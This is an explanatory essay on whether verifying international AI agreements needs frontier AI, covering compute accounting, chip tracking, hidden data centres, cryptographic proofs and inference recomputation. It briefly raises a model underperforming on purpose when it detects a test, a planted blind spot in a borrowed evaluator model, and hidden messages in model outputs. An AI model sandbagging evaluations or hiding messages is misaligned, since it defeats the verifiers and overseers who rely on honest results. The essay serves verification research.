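# Does Verifying AI Agreements Require Frontier AI?

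## The argument that a verifier needs frontier AI

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps its obligations. States that agree to limit or supervise advanced AI will want such checks, because each could gain by secretly breaking the limits while the others keep to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well each state can tell if the others comply. Some checks, such as counting the chips in a building or measuring its electricity use, are easy to describe, even if they are hard to carry out. Others require someone to judge what an AI model can do, and perhaps only an evaluator with equally capable AI can make that judgement. If so, an international body without its own frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) could not verify some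 of the most important agreements, and the few states and companies that have such models would be left to check one another.

### Two sample obligations

A treaty might have one clause that bans training runs above a set amount of compute and another that bans deploying any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon.

Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the model, which is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, the computing work that chips do, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The compute of a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each does per second, times the running time in seconds. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for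 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The arithmetic is simple, but finding the chips and getting honest figures for what they did is difficult. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways of detecting oversized training runs and unauthorised data centres. Some need little or no access to the suspected state, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about advanced hardware. A verifier can use these methods without assessing what the trained model can do.

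The bioweapon clause raises different problems. Help is "substantial" only by comparison with what a person could manage with textbooks and a search engine, and what helps a novice may be useless to a virologist. Even if the drafters settle those questions, the verifier must still assess a claim about everything the model might do for anyone who asks in any way. One session in which the model supplies a working protocol is enough to show a breach, but a thousand sessions without one are much weaker evidence of compliance, since the testers may have asked badly or the model may have an ability that a cleverer user would find. A weak tester can therefore prove a breach but has trouble proving compliance, which is what a complying state wants the verifier to do.

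Testing of this kind is evaluation, which produces facts about a model. Verification uses such facts to judge whether a party is complying with the agreement. Monitoring is the continuous collection of information, such as power readings from a data centre, and it contributes to verification once someone compares that information with a party's obligations. Enforcement is how the other parties respond to a breach.

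The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by a panel of independent scientists, uses "verification" more broadly, to mean the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. This covers a developer's claims about its own test results as well as a state's treaty duties. The brief lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting parties demonstrate compliance. The third matters here because a state that wants to show it is complying has a reason to help its verifier, and much of the case against needing frontier AI relies on that help.

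### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The agreements worth having limit what AI can do.
2. Nobody can find out what a model can do except by drawing out its full ability.
3. Drawing that ability out, and judging it, takes AI about as capable as the model.
4. The verifier must control that AI itself.

If all four premises hold, the verifier of an agreement worth having needs its own frontier AI as soon as the inspected party has a frontier model. If premise 1 is false, the verifier may need no AI at all. If only premise 4 is false, it still needs frontier AI but can borrow it.

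Premise 1 fits what many people ask of an agreement. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, divides the risks they had in mind into uses of AI, such as impersonating a human, and behaviours, such as being able to develop chemical weapons or replicate without human intervention. A ban on such abilities is a limit on what AI can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concedes that ideal coordination might rest on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The paper uses compute thresholds as a proxy because AI safety is too poorly understood for a detailed discussion of the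 better goal.

Refuting premise 1 would take an agreement that restricts only inputs or conduct and still removes most of the danger. Compute limits are the obvious candidate, but how well they substitute for capability limits is disputed. Rules of conduct are another, but their scope can depend on capability. For example, a rule that models with dangerous cyber skills must stay offline restricts conduct, but somebody has to decide which models have those skills. An agreement is a full counterexample to the premise only if its drafters can define both what it requires and which models it covers without testing any.

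The best support for premise 2 comes from a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which says that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is not yet adequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but nobody can yet detect a bioweapons capability from a model's weights with comparable confidence. Evaluators therefore have to test the model, using prompts, tools and extra training to get the best performance it can give (elicitation).

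Premise 2 would be refuted by an interpretability method that reliably showed a model lacked an ability, or by a way to rule the ability out from the model's compute and training data. A crude forecast of the second kind already works for very small models. If a student trains a language model from scratch on one laptop, nobody needs to test it for a virologist's skills. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a universal claim. It is most plausible for models near the frontier, which are also the ones an agreement would mostly cover.

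The argument depends most on premise 3, which is an empirical claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not address how capable an evaluator's own AI must be, but there are reasons to believe the premise. An evaluator has to find the approach that brings out a model's ability and then recognise success. If a model proposes a route to a pathogen that no expert has considered, a weaker system may be unable to tell whether the route would work. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might also perform below its ability in the test.

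However, judging is often easier than doing. For example, a simple program can record whether a cyberattack on a simulated network reaches the target machine. The evaluator can also have the inspected model itself work on the test, with more time, better software and further training. Biology is harder to judge, because confirming that a protocol works takes laboratory work that a responsible evaluator will not do. Experiments would refute premise 3 if they showed that evaluators with older AI, given good access and enough time, get about the same results from frontier models as evaluators with the newest AI. The phrase "about as capable" does not specify how far behind the verifier's AI can be before it starts to miss things. If it could be several years behind, premise 3 would be false in any form that matters to an international body.

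Premise 4 is about trust. An inspected party that lends the verifier its AI could tune that AI to overlook things. If a rival state lends the AI, the inspected party may fear that its secrets will reach that rival. A lender could also withdraw its AI. CNA's October 2026 report *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* mentions that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on US laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. The block covered the models being tested, not the institute's own tools, but a government that can block one could presumably block the other.

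An arrangement in which neither side has to trust the lender would refute premise 4. The security publication Lawfare explains the cryptographic idea behind most proposals. One party runs code on its private data and shows the other party the result, and the other party can be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data without seeing the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version called confidential computing, which recent chips already support. The developer and the evaluator both review the code, which then runs on the developer's private model and the evaluator's private test questions. The board's brief adds that this confidentiality probably would not withstand every state-level attacker. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, and Harack and colleagues include a similar facility in one of their schemes.

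All of this protects the model and the questions, but it gives less assurance about a borrowed evaluator that is itself an AI model. Both sides can review ordinary code line by line, but by the reasoning of premise 2, they cannot tell from reading a model's weights whether the lender has planted a blind spot. They would have to test the evaluator too, and it is not obvious what they could use to test it.

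### Running a check, designing it, keeping it secure

The four premises concern AI that a verifier uses while it runs a check. A verifier might also need frontier AI to design the check or to keep it secure afterwards, and it can have one of these needs without the others.

Design is the least troubling use of frontier AI in verification. Designers may want a very capable model to help invent a tamper-detecting meter or a cryptographic protocol, but anyone can do this work, and the parties can take their time examining the finished design. Designers could use the help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports widely varying expert estimates for verification mechanisms that are built into AI hardware and robust enough for use between states. The most optimistic is that they could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that they are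 impossible.

Security is harder because the opponent keeps improving. A power meter in a data centre doesn't need AI to run, but the inspected state could use its frontier models to look for flaws in the meter's software. According to the brief, verification between geopolitical rivals would need hardware and software that detect and respond to tampering, and several states would have to audit both for backdoors. So even a verifier that does no capability evaluations could need frontier AI, or an ally that has it, to defend its instruments.

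In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. They name three complementary approaches to checking those claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by these names, the methods that the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists fit the three approaches: human-led audits and whistleblower protection are oversight-based, software that leaves hard-to-falsify audit trails is proof-based, and mechanisms in or around the chips are infrastructure-based.

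All three are available for the compute clause. Inspectors can visit a data centre, a developer can supply a cryptographic record of its training run, and meters can show what the chips were doing. According to the brief, compute suits these methods because frontier AI requires it, large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and controlled, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The brief also describes a scheme that needs no new hardware. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and firms that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access.

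Proof and infrastructure can only partly verify compliance with the bioweapon clause. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the verification-tool developer amodo, gives as a sample claim that the model being served on certain machines is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. The brief also lists compliance with safety-evaluation protocols among the things a verifier could check today or soon. But even a perfect record that a model passed a test is only as reliable as the test. Judging whether the test would have exposed the ability requires oversight by people and whatever AI they have, and premise 3 applies to that oversight. It doesn't apply to much other oversight, such as counting server racks or interviewing engineers, which needs no model.

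### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, there appears to be no international agreement on frontier AI that includes a verification system. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House gave the same deadline but called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

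Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed a separate, formal round of talks between officials for 27 November, but whether the delegations met that day remains unconfirmed.

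Expectations for the dialogue were modest. Bessent hoped to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That exchange would not by itself let either state check the other. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* foresee a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Such a channel would rely on self-reporting. One of the experts, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo, thinks each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

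On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA reports that the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The signatories wanted frontier models cut off from external networks at first and placed under independent oversight. They considered voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord that six companies had recently signed, insufficient. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they blamed poor cybersecurity practice for some of the year's incidents and said stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented them.

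An inspectorate could do most of this work without frontier AI. It could check cables, permissions and software settings to see whether a test machine has a route to the internet. A registry needs honest reports and someone to follow them up. The inspectorate would still have to decide which models count as cyber-capable.

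## Counting chips and computation

An agreement can limit chips and computation, which avoids having to judge what a model can do. States could promise to keep their AI chips at declared sites, to cap how many they own, to cap the compute used to train any model, or to leave some data centres switched off or running only finished models. Checking these promises requires inspectors, meters and arithmetic. The hard parts are making the arithmetic precise enough and finding undeclared chips.

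### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four tasks. Their RAND working paper, which had not gone through peer review when it came out, deals with rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Anyone who owns or uses that much compute would have to declare it. The verifier would then have to establish that:

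- the declarations are accurate, so that each declared model or output really came from the declared work;
- the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
- known data centres do no large-scale work beyond what they declare;
- nobody has a large undeclared cluster of chips.

A party that wants to cheat only has to get past one of these checks and will pick the one most likely to fail, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

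The verifier needs to evaluate capabilities only when checking whether a declared model follows rules that mention capabilities. If the rules cap training compute, the verifier can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. A cap on how many chips a state may own is simpler still to verify. The verifier only has to confirm that there are no undeclared clusters, regardless of what the chips do.

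Baker and colleagues point out that the other inputs to AI are harder to account for than chips. Training data and algorithms take up very little physical space. Electricity is hard to hide in large amounts, but almost everyone uses it, so a verifier who tried to account for all of it would intrude on users unrelated to AI, such as hospitals and steelworks.

### From the factory to the data centre

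*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors mainly track chips rather than look for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. Several distant sites may also be able to train one model together, so that no single building looks important. AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point to other bottlenecks: three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

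Inspectors would record the identity of each new chip at the plant and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping. The buyer would enter the chip and its location in a registry, and update the entry whenever the chip moves or changes owner. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to check that the chips are there, and use cameras to detect any that leave.

Inspectors can check a random sample of a site's chips rather than finding every one. If the operator has secretly moved 5% of the chips, a sample of 100 serial numbers has a better than 99% chance of including at least one missing chip's. If it has moved only 1%, the chance falls to 63%, and the inspectors need a sample of about 300 to reach 95%.

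According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could set up a registry and start counting chips within a year if they were willing to let inspectors in. The first count would be difficult because millions of chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. Chips could also report their own location by responding to signals from servers in known places, since the delay in a chip's response would show roughly how far away it was. This method avoids an inspection, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who copied the key could make another device respond in the chip's place. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough against a capable state, and more secure chips would take at least two years to develop.

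Once the chips are at a known site, the verifier can measure how they are used. Electricity meters on each server show when its chips are running. Network taps, which are devices on the network cables, can record a sample of the data that passes between chips.

The easiest case to verify is a data centre whose operator has promised to keep it idle. Chips can't compute without power, and a meter and a camera are enough to confirm that they have no power.

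Data centres whose operators have promised to run only finished models are harder to verify, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to restrict them physically. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which chips have to keep exchanging large sets of corrections to the model's weights. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without seeing the operator's code. The paper describes this as one of the most effective options if states need verification soon. But the limits might also block permitted work on images and video, and they could become useless if developers change how they train models.

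### Comparing declared work with capacity

A data centre that does a mixture of permitted work needs compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computation the chips could have done, subtracts the work the operator has declared, and examines the remainder.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed (their utilisation). Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and the site's total is

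10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the declared work accounts for 95% of this computation, the other 5% could hide a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it accounts for 99%, the other 1% could hide a run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Even honest, careful inspectors can't reliably detect a run smaller than their margin of error.

Whether these margins are narrow enough depends on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development, four of which set a strict limit on training compute: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. At the example site, a 5% margin would be too wide for the lowest cap but easily narrow enough for the others, while a 1% margin would be narrow enough for all four.

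But margins add up across sites. A state with a million such chips could do about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and 1% of that is about three times the 10²⁵ cap. To exploit that margin, the state would have to combine small amounts of spare capacity from many sites into one training run, which would probably waste some of it. Even so, a margin that is acceptable for one data centre may be too wide for a country.

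Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, which can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues, and cannot easily be read from a power meter. Suppose the operator in the example declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work and the verifier assumes 40% utilisation. The declared work then accounts for all 90 days. But if the operator actually reached 50%, it finished in 72 days and had 18 days left, enough for another 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier could close this gap by assuming 50%, but then an honest operator that only reached 40% would be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours.

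Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to narrow the margin. The first is to assume that operators run their chips efficiently, using figures from similar work elsewhere, and to help honest operators reach that standard. The second is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. However, chips often repeat calculations during training when that is quicker than fetching the earlier results from memory, so they do more operations than the model requires. The verifier has to decide how much repetition to allow. The third is to compare the detailed pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

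None of these gives an exact answer. The paper concludes that external measurement suits agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computation. When the figures don't match, the verifier can ask for an explanation, then inspect that site more intensively before anyone treats the discrepancy as a breach. All of this assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to confirm by re-running samples of it or checking signed records made by the chips.

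### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle carry out all four verification tasks alone, so using several gives the verifier a backup if one fails. The layers are at very different stages of development.

| Layer | What it does | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Some versions are common, but they are probably not secure enough against a state |
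| Network taps | Added devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements show how much the chips did, and trusted machines check the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain and the equipment needs building |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, with uncertain effectiveness |
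| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and well precedented, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence with or without the other side's help | In use already, but other countries find the results hard to check |

The layers that rely on people could therefore start before the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on both research and equipment. The number of chips is also a problem, since replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors are cheaper, but precise accounting may need one for every chip. Using one per server rack would save money but make the accounting less precise.

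Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they deliberately assume difficult conditions. They suppose that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Their main finding is that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware alone. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think they could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine a jointly guarded data centre with special-purpose verification devices installed in ordinary ones.

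They are much less hopeful about mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, where military secrecy and technical limits both hinder detailed checks. They also find that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and reduce the security worries that come with inspections.

The report's "no" for data centres today is compatible with the claim that inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately. The verdict of Harack and colleagues is about proving what the chips computed, whereas counting only shows where they are. A treaty could start with counting and add limits on computation as the technology matures.

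### Chips that nobody declared

Even perfect accounting at every known site is no use if a state has a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, build their analysis around this problem. They divide chip control into three sub-problems: stopping violations at monitored sites, ensuring new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing hidden chips.

The first two problems have a crude last resort. Inspectors can have the power cut at a monitored site, and governments can halt production at the few plants that make advanced chips. These measures would still work if a violation took far fewer chips than it does now, although enforcement would cost more. They would also be drastic, since they could interrupt valuable or essential services. The paper leaves aside legal and political obstacles, and it doesn't examine how the United States and China would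 each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Cutting the power also works only at data centres that have been found.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips it counts worldwide, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources, so an inspectorate might locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owning company, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a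 hidden cluster and does not show that one exists.

Satellites can help find large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and has to remove as much heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

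The 10-megawatt limit is based on one open-source classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A high detection rate also does not show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake.

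Electricity records have a similar weakness. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At that level, a data centre's power use resembles that of many ordinary businesses. A state could also generate its own power or refuse to share the records.

The danger posed by a hidden site depends on the cap. With the chips and the 40% utilisation of the earlier example, sites of different sizes would take this long to reach the three proposed limits:

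| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

To break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a state would have to hide around 80,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this difficult but don't rule it out if the state deliberately conceals them. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month would take only about 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before the other parts of a control system. As developers learn to get dangerous abilities from less compute, the sites that inspectors need to find will shrink, and smaller sites have fewer employees, documents and other signs that could reveal them.

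If tracking new chips from the factory works, the only chips left to find are those not counted when the agreement began. These will make up a shrinking share of the world's total as production continues, but a state could still do a lot with them in the first few years.

### What people can reveal

Even if a site leaves no visible trace, its staff may know about it. Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project would also need people to build and maintain the data centre and supply its chips.

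An agreement could require relevant employees to make regular visits to an office the verifier controls. Because everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. Employees could check the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, and the verifier could offer rewards or help with asylum. The obvious countermeasure is to use a small team of loyal people who each know only part of the project. Baker and colleagues admit they can't say how well whistleblowing would work against a government determined to prevent it. They also expect it to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

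National intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's consent. An international body would have no such agency, and states are unlikely to let it create one. It would depend on tips from its more powerful members, and other members might reasonably wonder what those states had withheld. This dependence could arise even under an agreement that required no capability evaluation.

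Other evidence can help inspectors decide where to look. They could compare a company's accounts with its declared activities, ask suppliers who has bought specialised equipment, or examine a data centre's plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. None of these methods is reliable enough alone, but each makes concealment harder.

### Where ordinary machine learning helps

Some of these checks produce more data than people can easily review. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, could search satellite images for likely data centres or use power readings to distinguish chips that are training a model from chips that are running a finished one.

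Power readings alone are weak evidence against a state willing to spend money disguising its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code. The inspectors would record the chips' power use while watching the chips do permitted work, and afterwards would need only the power readings to see whether the pattern had changed. Baker and colleagues consider simple classification a useful supplement, but too coarse to complete any of their four tasks.

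A verifier doesn't need a frontier model for this. The categories are narrow, the verifier can train the classifier on known examples, and an inspector can visit a flagged building. More capable AI would also help little, because the main limitation is the information in the data. If a small data centre and a supermarket have the same cooling equipment on the roof, a satellite image may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

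The technical checks that Baker and colleagues work out in detail don't assume an AI evaluator either. They design these checks as fixed software that the parties could specify in advance, in case neither human nor AI auditors are available. But they see possible uses for a capable model, such as examining declared code and training data for signs of an attempt to mislead the verifier. An AI auditor could adapt its tests as it worked, and its memory of the developer's secrets could be erased afterwards, unlike a human inspector's. In 2025 they were still unsure when AI agents would be reliable enough for the job.

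## Proving which computation was run

Compute accounting starts with the operator's declaration of what its chips did. To confirm the declaration, a verifier must show that a stated program, run on stated data, gave a stated result. Because this claim is exact, a verifier with modest computers can often check it, even when the program is a frontier model that the verifier could not have built.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

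Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number, and someone who could never find the factors of a 600-digit number can still tell when proposed factors are wrong.

Most of an AI model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and this can also be checked quickly. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, works out B × r and then A × (B × r), and compares the result with C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this takes about 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer than the 10¹² needed to multiply A by B the ordinary way. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than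 a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 checks with fresh random columns. The checker must choose the columns after seeing C, because a cheat who knew them in advance could prepare a false C that passes.

Interactive proofs apply the same idea to long computations. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier questions it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a widely used version called sumcheck, which proves that a huge list of numbers adds up to a given total. A list of 2ⁿ numbers takes n rounds, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion numbers. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover replies with a short formula that has to agree with its previous reply. A prover that started with a false total has to keep giving false replies to stay consistent, and the verifier will almost certainly catch it by the last round.

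A more capable prover is no more likely to get a false claim past the verifier, because success depends on guessing random numbers that the verifier hasn't chosen yet. Some researchers hope to extend the idea to inexact claims by having two AIs debate before a weaker judge.

### Fixing the claim in advance

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives the same one. In a hash commitment, an operator hands over the fingerprint of a model's weights. This reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the operator can no longer swap them for others unnoticed.

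An operator can also commit to a large dataset and later reveal only part of it. The operator splits the data into, say, a million blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains. To prove that a block was in the dataset without revealing the others, the operator supplies that block and 20 intermediate fingerprints, and the verifier uses them to recalculate the final one.

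Training changes the weights at every step, so the operator has to commit repeatedly. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of every step, which verifiers would occasionally challenge. A naive version would be far too long and too slow to check, so the design uses different kinds of fingerprint for the weights, the data, and the optimiser state (the running figures that guide each update). The optimiser state's fingerprint only has to show that the state does not change between the end of one step and the start of the next. The weights' fingerprint lets a verifier later match any saved copy of the model to the record.

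An operator can commit to the wrong weights or to a fictitious dataset, and the fingerprint will look like any other. The verifier still has to test whether the committed data, code and weights are consistent with each other.

### Re-running a random sample

The direct test is to run the computation again. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could use this to check each other's training runs. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and log the copy's fingerprint. The operator would keep a transcript of the run, with the settings, the data in order, and intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. When an inspector found a fingerprint on a chip, the operator would have to produce a transcript that leads to those exact weights. The random timing prevents the operator from swapping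 in innocent weights just before the chip logs them.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original. The verifier can instead rerun a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints. For each segment, it loads the first checkpoint on a trusted machine, trains on the declared data, and checks whether this produces the second checkpoint.

The odds are the same as when inspectors sample a site's chips. If 1% of the declared segments are false, 300 random picks find at least one of them with probability

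1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This formula doesn't depend on what the model can do, so the result is the same for a toy model and the most capable one.

The verifier does need computers. If an operator divides a run of 10²⁷ FLOP into 100,000 equal segments, re-running 300 of them takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 87 days on a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation. Shorter segments would reduce this work but require storing more checkpoints. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints already need 200 petabytes.

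Sampling is much weaker against rare cheating. If one of the 100,000 segments is false, 300 picks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. The number of picks needed for a 95% chance of detection is roughly 3 divided by the share of segments that are false, so it takes 3,000 picks if 0.1% are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are. Sampling is therefore better at catching an operator that disguises a large amount of computation than one that slips a little forbidden data into an otherwise honest run.

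Shavit uses similar reasoning to decide how many chips to inspect. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is roughly the share of chips used in the forbidden run, times the chance that a chip used in the run logged a fingerprint in the period. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites in 2021. Catching a run half as large would take twice as many inspectors.

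These probabilities hold only if the operator commits to its transcript before the verifier chooses the segments, and cannot predict or influence the choice. Both sides must also trust the machines that do the re-run, which hold the operator's secrets while they work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls shared computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed the problem. Most agreed on an outline in which monitoring devices outside the chips send data to a verification cluster that has tightly limited outgoing connections, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

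A further assumption is that nobody can construct a false transcript that re-runs correctly. Shavit considers this plausible but doesn't prove it, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem.

### When honest runs differ

Recomputation also assumes that two honest runs give the same result, and often they don't. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A calculator that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,001 if it adds the two small numbers together first. AI chips may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through one large model gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely next word.

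A second source of variation is that language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. DiFR requires the operator to use a random seed that the verifier also knows, so both should make the same choices. The verifier runs the text through its own trusted copy of the model and measures how far each of the operator's tokens falls short of the one the verifier would have picked. It averages these scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware. Checking is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the verifier can process all of it at once.

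In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished honest runs from runs of a compressed version of the same model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It did less well when honest operators used different equipment. For one model, variation between two types of Nvidia chip made it hard to detect a small change in the setting that controls randomness.

Any tolerance for honest error also gives a cheat some room, for example to hide messages in the output. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that much of this tolerance may be unnecessary. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work between chips, and handled the same number of requests at once. The exceptions were a few routines that add up results in whatever order they arrive.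 Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record only one extra number per pass through the model.

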